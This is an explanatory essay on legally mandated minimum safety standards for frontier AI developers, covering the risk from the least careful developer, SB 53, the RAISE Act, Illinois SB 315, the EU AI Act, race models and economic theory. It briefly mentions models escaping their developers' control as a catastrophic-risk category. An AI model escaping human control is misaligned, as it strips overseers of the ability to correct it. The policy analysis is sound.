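# Universal minimum safety standards for AI developers and the problem of the least careful developer

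## The problem and the laws proposed as a remedy

Universal minimum safety standards are legal rules that bind every company building the most powerful AI models, including companies that don't want to follow them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that partly do this. Much of the case for such standards rests on the risk from the least careful developer, meaning the one whose models are most likely to cause a catastrophe, given both how capable the models are and how little care the company takes. If an accident at one company can harm everybody, good safety practices at other companies do not protect anyone from it.

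### Why the average misleads

Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch. Each has trained a model that can write software, summarise scientific papers and, if nothing stops it, coach an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous virus. The two models are equally good at all of this. Alder spends two months before release finding out what its model can do. It trains the model to refuse requests about viruses, watches for users who try to get round the refusals, and guards the model's files against theft. Birch runs a few quick tests and releases its model the week training ends. Suppose that Alder's model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and Birch's has a 2% chance. (These numbers are only for illustration. Nobody knows the real ones.)

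The two companies' average risk is about 1%. But the public is safe for the year only if neither company causes a catastrophe. If the two risks are independent, the chance of that is 0.999 × 0.98, or about 97.9%, so the chance of a catastrophe is 2.1%, about twice the average. The gap widens as more developers join. If four companies as careful as Alder operate alongside Birch, the average falls to just under 0.5%, which makes the industry look safer, but the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 2.4%.

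Nearly all of the risk in the two-company case comes from Birch. Even if Alder made its model perfectly safe, the total would fall only from 2.1% to 2%. Lowering it much further requires changing what Birch does. Birch may have little reason to change, since caution takes time and money and a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company.

The danger a developer poses depends on its model's capability as well as its care. If Birch's model were too weak to help anyone make a virus, Birch could be quite sloppy without endangering many people, and it would not be the least careful developer in the sense above. A moderately careful company with a much stronger model might be the least careful developer in that sense.

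California's legislators had a similar concern when they passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's frontier AI law. In their findings, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they acknowledged that the major developers publish safety policies voluntarily. They added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats both points almost word for word.

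### Which harms, models and companies

The three state laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Dangerous information does not count if people could already find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

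The states use a compute threshold to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. A law applies when the amount of calculation used to train a model exceeds the threshold. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation such as an addition or multiplication. All three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations a second a little over three years. The count includes the original training run and any later training the developer does to adjust or improve the model.

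A frontier developer is a company that trains models above the threshold set in a law. The states also define a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and they impose most of the duties only on these companies. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

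Some developers keep their models on their own computers and let customers send in questions. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. The difference matters for Alder's precautions because a company that runs its own model can watch how customers use it and tighten the safeguards later, but cannot do either for a copy on somebody else's machine.

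### From a pledge in Seoul to a legal minimum

Companies began writing down how they would handle these risks before any of the four laws required it. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

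Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do when it finds them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also sets out the steps a framework should follow. The company first sets a threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explains how it chose it. It then checks how close its models are to that threshold before release and, where appropriate, during training. It describes in advance the protections that would keep the risk below the threshold. If no protection would be enough, the company commits not to develop or release the model.

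Alder's framework might include a commitment that, if testers find that the model gives an amateur real help in making a virus, the company will hold it back until its safeguards withstand determined attempts to break them. A few companies had written similar policies before the summit. At Seoul, companies made a common promise to publish such a framework by a deadline.

The Seoul commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them. Birch could decline to sign, or sign and then publish something vague. A floor is meant to remove that choice by setting a legal minimum of safety practice for every developer within a law's scope, whether or not the developer agreed to it. Companies can still do more than the minimum.

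Governments have other tools for dealing with a company like Birch, which are easily confused with a floor. Under a licensing system, Birch would need a regulator's permission before it trained or released a model, and the regulator could refuse. New York's law resembles licensing in form, because a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But under the New York State Senate text, the statement only has to include such things as the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The state gets no general power to judge a model's safety and refuse permission. Illinois has a similar filing rule.

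Liability applies after harm has occurred. If Birch's model helped someone release a virus, the victims could sue, and the prospect of paying them might make Birch more careful beforehand. But a catastrophe could easily cost more than Birch owns. California nearly expanded liability in 2024 with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that critics objected to the bill's new liability for harms from AI and to its requirement that developers build a means of shutdown into their models. The New York and Illinois laws give private citizens no right to sue over a breach, although both leave rights under other laws unchanged.

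A ban would stop Alder as well as Birch. The EU's AI Act bans some systems, such as those that manipulate people or unfairly score them in ways that threaten their rights. But it lets a company build and sell the most advanced models as long as the company meets certain duties.

### The four regimes

After the veto, California's lawmakers passed a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Singer and Phillips-Robins call it the first US state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It lets each large developer choose the standards and methods in its own safety framework, then requires the developer to follow that framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind this approach. Because companies hold much of the technical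 expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the means to check their claims.

New York's law initially differed more from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments brought the act into line with SB 53. Illinois followed the same template later in 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, and added a yearly outside audit.

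| Regime | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Publish a detailed safety framework and follow it | State Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
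| Illinois: SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit | State Attorney General, with the state's emergency management agency | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| European Union: AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced | Document every model; assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most advanced | AI Office of the European Commission | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

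Illinois's disclosure requirement and whistleblower protections apply from the start of 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The safety framework and audit requirements, which most directly affect how a developer handles risk, apply from the start of 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

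Each of these laws is a state law, and New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. But the companies concerned sell their models all over the country, so Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws together a de facto national standard. The states have also started to set up the offices that will administer these laws. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and by then the Department of Financial Services had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

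The European rules cover a wider group of companies, because they apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. All of them must keep certain documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose what the AI Act calls systemic risks, must also address the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, which overlap with the American list. It also mentions harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the state definitions of catastrophic risk leave out.

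The act states these duties in fairly general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) sets out the detail and offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way. The Code is separate from a newer EU code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations had signed by August 2026 and which does not address catastrophic risk.

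## How a floor would lower the total risk

The calculation for Alder and Birch works for any number of developers. Write p_i for the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe in a given year, so that 1 − p_i is the chance that it does not. If the risks are independent, multiplying these second numbers together gives the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is whatever remains:

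P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together, for every developer".

### Five developers and three rules

Suppose five developers have yearly risks of 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 86.4%, so the total risk P is about 13.6%.

Suppose a law could cap each developer's risk directly. No real law can, because nobody knows how to measure these risks. The cap represents whatever testing, security or delay would bring a developer's risk down to the capped level.

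| Rule | The five risks under the rule | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% | 13.6% |
| Cap of 2% on everyone | 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 2% | 5.9% |
| Cap of 1% that misses the riskiest developer | 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 10% | 12.7% |
| Cap of 12% on everyone | 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% | 13.6% |

The 2% cap changes the behaviour of one company and removes more than half of the total risk. The 1% cap is stricter and also changes one company's behaviour, but it doesn't cover the riskiest developer, so the total falls by less than a percentage point. If it did, P would be 3.9%. The 12% cap applies to all five developers but doesn't change what any of them does.

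These results depend on how unevenly the developers share the risk. If all five had the same risk, about 2.9% each, P would still be 13.6%, but a 2% cap would lower it only to 9.6%. When the individual risks are small, P is close to their sum, which is 14% here, so removing a percentage point of risk from any company lowers P by about the same amount. The least careful developer matters so much in the example because it has the most risk to remove. Its risk may also be the easiest to remove, since a company that has run hardly any tests can start with the obvious ones.

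### When the assumptions change

The risks might not be independent. Two companies could rely on the same flawed safeguard, or one group of criminals could use the same trick on several models. At one extreme, the catastrophes overlap completely, so that whenever a safer developer has one, every riskier developer has one too. P is then the largest individual risk, 10%. At the other extreme, two developers never cause a catastrophe in the same year, and P is the sum of the individual risks, 14%. A 2% cap on everyone lowers P from 10% to 2% in the first case and from 14% to 6% in the second, so the benefit is about eight percentage points either way. But with complete overlap, the 1% cap that misses the riskiest developer doesn't lower P, because that developer still causes a catastrophe in any year when one of the others would have.

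There is some evidence that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured shared errors among 38 models on a scale where zero means no more than chance. The pairs whose writing was most alike scored 0.167, while the pairs whose writing differed most scored 0.086, which is still above chance.

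A shared wrong answer on a test is very different from a shared catastrophe, so we can't tell from these studies how much the risks overlap. The studies do make it hard to believe that the risks are fully independent. A floor might even increase the overlap if it led every developer to rely on the same test and that test missed a danger.

A careless developer such as Birch might also have weak models. If the fifth company's models were so far behind that its risk was only 0.5%, P would be about 4.4%, and the 2% cap would change nothing.

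The weak company may not stay weak, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. If real companies behave like this, a company that is behind could pick up careless habits while its models are harmless and keep them as it catches up.

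The formula also counts only the first catastrophe, which is right for a disaster that nobody survives. If the five risks stayed the same for ten years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout the decade would be about 23% with no floor and 55% with the 2% cap.

But the state laws define catastrophic risk to include incidents that kill a few dozen people, which society would survive. For such harms, the expected number of incidents is more useful than the chance of at least one. It is the sum of the individual risks, 0.14 a year without a floor and 0.06 with the 2% cap, however much those risks overlap. If the floor proved too low, legislators could also raise it after a first accident, so getting it right beforehand is less urgent than it would be for an irreversible disaster.

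### The lowest dyke

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit everybody whether or not they help to pay. Usually the total benefit depends on the sum of the contributions. In a weakest-link public good, a type introduced into economic theory in 1983, everybody gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this as X = min x_i, where x_i is what person i contributes and X is what everybody receives.

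Brooks retells the standard example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The residents of Anarchia, a low-lying island, each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. If one resident wants a three-metre dyke but the neighbour builds only one metre, the extra two metres would protect nobody, so the first resident also stops at one metre.

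Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when people choose their effort separately, they all match one another, and many shared levels of effort are stable, from zero up to a maximum. The person with the lowest benefit relative to cost determines that maximum. When costs differ between people, adding more people tends to make the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost of effort is very high.

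The weakest-link theory gives some reason for hope, because anyone who skimps on safety also lowers their own protection and so gains little by leaving the work to others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed experimentally the prediction that weakest-link goods produce the least free riding. A catastrophe would harm an AI company's managers too, but most of the harm would fall on outsiders, so the managers may want less protection than the public does.

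The five-developer formula treats the risks as independent, so extra care by any company lowers the total, and the contributions come close to adding up. It would become a weakest-link problem if the risks overlapped completely, because P would then depend only on the riskiest developer. Hirshleifer also describes cases in between, which rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give more weight to the smaller ones. AI risks that partly overlap probably belong in that range.

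Varian's analysis also gives an argument for a floor. In the weakest-link case, making people pay for any failure regardless of fault doesn't in general produce the best level of effort. A standard of due care does better. Under it, a court sets a level of care, and anyone who falls below that level pays the other party's losses if the system fails. If the court picks the level that is best for everyone together, and each party expects the other to meet it, neither gains by doing less. The standard also gives the parties one level to settle on when many would be stable.

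Brooks objects that the Anarchia example ignores an obvious option. The nervous resident can build a dyke round all his land, including the border with his neighbour, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. Governments can defend against certain AI risks in a similar way, by stockpiling vaccines or paying for repairs to vulnerable software. These measures help no matter which company's model causes the damage. The better they work, the less the total risk depends on the least careful developer. It's harder to see an equivalent defence against a highly capable model that had escaped human control.

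### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the developers' risks, which have so far been assumed, could arise. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can win by being more capable or by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

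A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to the second attitude in September 2026. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he ruled out a pause because China would not pause, and said "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

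Take the case where the teams don't know anybody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ/(en)

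If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

With μ and the enmity e both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams settle on 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity brings two teams to complete safety and lowers the chance of disaster with five teams to 60%. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability.

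Only the winner can cause a disaster here, which is the biggest difference from the five-developer example, where every company adds to the danger. A careless team with no hope of winning adds no risk itself, but a team close behind the leader can raise the risk by making the leader hurry. When all the capabilities are public, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e (up to a maximum of 1), so a narrow lead means few precautions. A floor that stopped the second team from skimping on safety would let the leader be more careful without losing.

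Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and making agreements to leave the dangerous equilibrium. Their model has no legal minimum, but one is easy to add. In the two-team case with a 50% chance of disaster, a rule that nobody may go below a safety level of 0.8 puts both teams at 0.8 and cuts the chance to 20%. If the rule binds only one team, the other's best choice is a safety level of about 0.69, and the chance of disaster is about 27%. The unbound team becomes more careful than it was without the rule, because the rule already gives it an edge over its rival. In this model, a floor that binds only one team still brings most of the benefit.

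*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each company's work adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. When they race, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lower it to 6%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way and the chance falls to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. The two unrestrained companies still create most of the danger. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the rule concerns speed rather than safety practices. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of covering every company than for how much any actual law would achieve.

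Other race models differ from the simplest account in places. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they can expect success to leave them worse off. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and two firms that are tied cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. Firms may therefore be least able to restrain themselves when each step looks only slightly dangerous.

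### The six premises

The argument that a floor would greatly reduce the total risk needs six things to be true:

1. The least careful developer carries much of the total risk.
2. The law reaches that developer.
3. The law requires more care than that developer already takes.
4. The authorities detect breaches.
5. A breach costs the developer more than compliance does.
6. Care does not fall elsewhere as a result.

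The least careful developer may not account for most of the total risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome, through the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several groups can take a dangerous step alone, the step happens as soon as the least worried group goes ahead. That reasoning fits a single irreversible step. But if each company poses an independent risk every year, four moderately careless companies could easily pose more danger together than one very careless company. Nobody has measured how unevenly the real risks are spread across developers, and the race models can't settle the question because they either assume a distribution of capabilities or treat all firms as identical.

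To lower the total risk substantially, a floor has to cover the riskiest developer and be strict enough to change what that developer does. A floor is binding if at least one developer it covers has to improve to meet it. In the example, the 1% cap that misses the riskiest developer is binding, because the company with a 2% risk has to improve, but it lowers the total risk of 13.6% by less than one percentage point. How strict a floor should be once it covers the riskiest developer is a further problem, which overlaps with the economic theory of minimum standards.

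The penalty needed to deter a breach depends on how likely the authorities are to detect it. Suppose that skipping the required precautions saves a company $40 million a year, and that the authorities catch one breach in four. A company that cares only about money will then comply only if getting caught costs it more than $160 million, counting the fine, lost customers and any court order to stop selling the model. If the authorities caught half of all breaches, the threshold would fall to $80 million. If a company still expects to profit from breaking the rule, the rule leaves P at 13.6%.

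The most obvious way care could fall elsewhere is that careful companies treat the minimum as the target. If all four of the safer developers relaxed to the 2% cap, P would be 9.6% instead of 5.9%, and about half the benefit would be lost. Under a cap on risk itself, P could not rise above 9.6% as long as everyone obeyed. Real laws don't guarantee that limit, because they regulate practices, and a company can carry out every required practice and still become more dangerous in some other way.

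Companies may respond to a floor by racing faster, which would cancel part of its benefit. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. But the companies also raise the share they devote to making AI more capable, from 50% to 75%. In a separate calculation, where safety research becomes more productive at no extra cost, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Risk still falls in both cases, though by less than it would if the companies kept to their old pace.

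A floor could also backfire by letting one company leave safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example for medicine. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue. If the law sets a low safety minimum for the specialist alone, the first company can cut its own spending, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The finished product can then be less safe than it would have been with no law. Suitable minimums for both firms avoid this and can leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its part. The American state laws don't have this design, because they apply mainly to the companies that train the underlying models. In the paper's numerical example, a minimum for the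 general-purpose developer alone raises safety slightly.

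## How high a floor must be to change the least careful developer

The 12% cap in the five-developer example was a non-binding floor, because all five companies already met it. The effect of a binding floor depends largely on how far it is above the least careful developer's current practice.

Suppose that Birch tests each new model for two days, Alder tests for two months, and a third company, Cedar, tests for two weeks. A legal minimum of two days would match the worst practice in the industry and change nothing. A minimum of two weeks, the median, would make Birch test seven times as long but would not affect the other two. A minimum of two months would make both Birch and Cedar test as long as Alder does.

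### Twelve safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give a rough idea of where these levels lie for real companies. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish one, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it is willing to accept. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards and security) and governance (who decides and who checks).

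Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

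| Where the floor sits | Score required | Which of the twelve would have to improve |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest score | 8% | None |
| The median | 18% | xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere |
| The highest score | 34% | All except Anthropic |
| The best provision on every criterion | 54% | All twelve |

Even the 8% floor would require changes from some companies outside the twelve if the law applied to them. Six of the Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments or published a framework.

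"Least careful" here also depends on how capable a developer's models are, so Cohere's low score doesn't by itself make it the least careful developer. Stelling and colleagues treat Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the leaders in capability. Of those five, only xAI would have to raise its score to meet a floor set at the median, and only by two percentage points.

xAI could make up those two points without improving its safeguards. Since the four headings count equally, it could raise its governance score from 16% to 24% and leave its score for treating risks at 5%, the lowest of the twelve. A law could prevent this by setting a separate minimum under each heading. If each minimum were at the median, xAI would have to raise its score for treating risks to 21%. Nine of the twelve companies would have to improve something, instead of five, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and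 G42 meet all four medians.

A floor at best practice looks most realistic for governance, where copying the best provisions would give a score of 75%, against a median of 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal audits, so AI companies could adopt them without inventing anything. For risk analysis, the same approach would give only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. A best-practice floor would also require almost nothing where the whole industry is weak. For example, nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none of the others scored above 10%.

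The study measures what companies have written, which can differ a lot from what they do. xAI said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Another company might take precautions that it never publishes. The scores also depend on whether a company has described a process, regardless of its quality, so a danger threshold set far too high can still earn a good score.

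The scoring involves judgement too. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, used broader evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Small differences such as xAI's two points therefore don't mean much. The gap between 18% and 54% is too large for these problems to explain, though the scores compare only documents.

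### When a minimum standard raises quality

The economic theory of minimum quality standards covers part of this problem. Leland showed in 1979 that quality tends to fall in markets where sellers know more than buyers. If patients can't tell a careful surgeon from a careless one, they will pay both the same. Careful surgeons have higher costs, so some of them leave, and average quality falls. A minimum standard keeps out the worst surgeons. Leland found that it makes people better off in several cases, although it generally isn't the ideal solution.

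According to a summary by Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably work better than a compulsory minimum. Certification tells patients which surgeons are good and lets them choose. It is less useful against AI catastrophes, because most of the victims would not be the company's customers and so could not have chosen a safer one. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable even where buyers are badly informed. So the fact that AI companies know more about their models than anyone else does is not enough to justify a minimum standard.

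A minimum standard can also affect companies that already exceed it. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that compete on both quality and price. For example, one company might sell a basic child car seat and another a safer, more expensive one. A legal minimum makes the first company improve its seat, so the two products become more alike and the companies have to compete harder on price. The second company then makes its seat even safer to reduce that competition. Ronnen argues that this strengthens the case for minimum standards on products that also protect people other than the buyer.

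The result depends on how the companies compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) finds that when firms compete over how much to produce, a mildly restrictive standard always reduces total welfare. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) finds that a standard raises average quality when three firms compete this way. For catastrophic risk, a rise in safety could be worth having even if it left the companies and their customers somewhat worse off.

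A bigger difficulty in applying Ronnen's result to AI is that customers gain little from some safety precautions. Parents will pay for a safer car seat, but a business that buys an AI model to write software has little use for precautions that stop strangers using it to make a virus. If Birch improved those precautions, Alder would not lose customers, so it would have no commercial reason to improve its own. The theory is therefore a good reason to raise the worst developer's standards, but only weak evidence that the best developers would raise theirs in response.

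In a model by Laufer and colleagues, a minimum imposed only on the specialist firm can make the general-purpose developer cut back on safety if the minimum is just below the level the two firms would reach without a law. They prove that this can't happen if the minimum is at or above that level.

In the paper's simplest example, the two firms would reach a safety level of 0.5 without a law. If they share the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. If a law then requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, the general-purpose developer does best by contributing nothing, because the specialist still makes a tiny profit when it supplies the whole 0.49. A floor set slightly below existing practice therefore lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

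Much higher floors work better in the same example. If the law requires 0.5 from the general-purpose developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both firms wanted a safer product, but neither could rely on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. Their result assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, so companies may be less keen on rules against catastrophic risk.

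It also matters who chooses the standard. Leland concluded that a profession setting its own standard would probably set it too high, while according to the Healthcare Economist summary, the standard could be too high or too low. A profession can gain from a very strict standard because it shuts out competitors and lets the remaining members charge more. The American state laws give large AI companies less of this incentive because smaller rivals are exempt from most of the duties. A company far below a proposed standard would have to spend a lot to reach it, so it has good reason to lobby for a lower one. A more careful company may be content with a law that requires what it already does. If lawmakers look for a text that both can accept, the result may be close to existing practice.

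### How SB 53 settled near existing practice

California's SB 53 was stricter in July 2025 than when the legislature passed it two months later. The bill was meant to follow the advice of experts whom Governor Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047. On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added yearly independent audits, arguing that the public shouldn't expect developers to assess themselves honestly. The audits would start in 2030 so that enough qualified auditors would be available. The committee also exempted companies with yearly revenue of $100 million or less, a figure Anthropic had suggested in its own proposal.

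Even this version left the choice of safety measures to the companies. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

Lawmakers then made a long series of cuts, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in September.

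| Provision | Before the cuts | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updating the definition of a large developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature every year |
| Assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models | Published | Confidential summary sent to the state |
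| Theft of model weights | Every case reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The audit requirement was probably the biggest loss. According to the San Francisco Public Press, only five companies met both the computing and revenue thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Only Anthropic had firmly committed in its framework to regular outside reviews of whether it was following its own rules, so an audit requirement would have demanded more of the other four than they had firmly committed to.

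Removing the Attorney General's power to change the definition had a limited effect, because even under the July bill the Attorney General could not have added poorly funded developers, or developers far behind the frontier, without a new law. The rewrite also extended the bill to developers with too little revenue to count as large. They had no duties under the July version, but now had to publish basic information and report serious incidents.

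It's hard to know who asked for which change. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill left the Assembly's appropriations committee weaker on 29 August, and that lawmakers weakened it again on 5 September, a week before the Assembly passed it. A spokesman for Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his office said it could not explain the individual edits.

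In the same September analysis, the committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. It also reproduced a letter in which Anthropic supported the bill and said that the requirements would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did. All five covered companies had already published safety frameworks, so the central duty to have one required nothing new of them. Some of the other duties did require a change. For example, a company could no longer release a major new model without any report on its risks, as xAI had done with Grok 4.

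New York set its floor at about the same level when it amended the RAISE Act to match SB 53. Existing practice appeals to legislators as a standard because nobody can plausibly say it's impossible to meet. California's lawmakers also knew that a more demanding bill might be vetoed, as SB 1047 was.

### Why a floor at existing practice can still help

A floor that changes nothing today can become binding later if a company's practices get worse. If competition pushed the riskiest company in the five-developer example from a 10% yearly risk to 20%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 13.6% to 23.2% without a floor, but only to 15.5% with the 12% cap, which had no effect before. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53 in its letter, warning that without it companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

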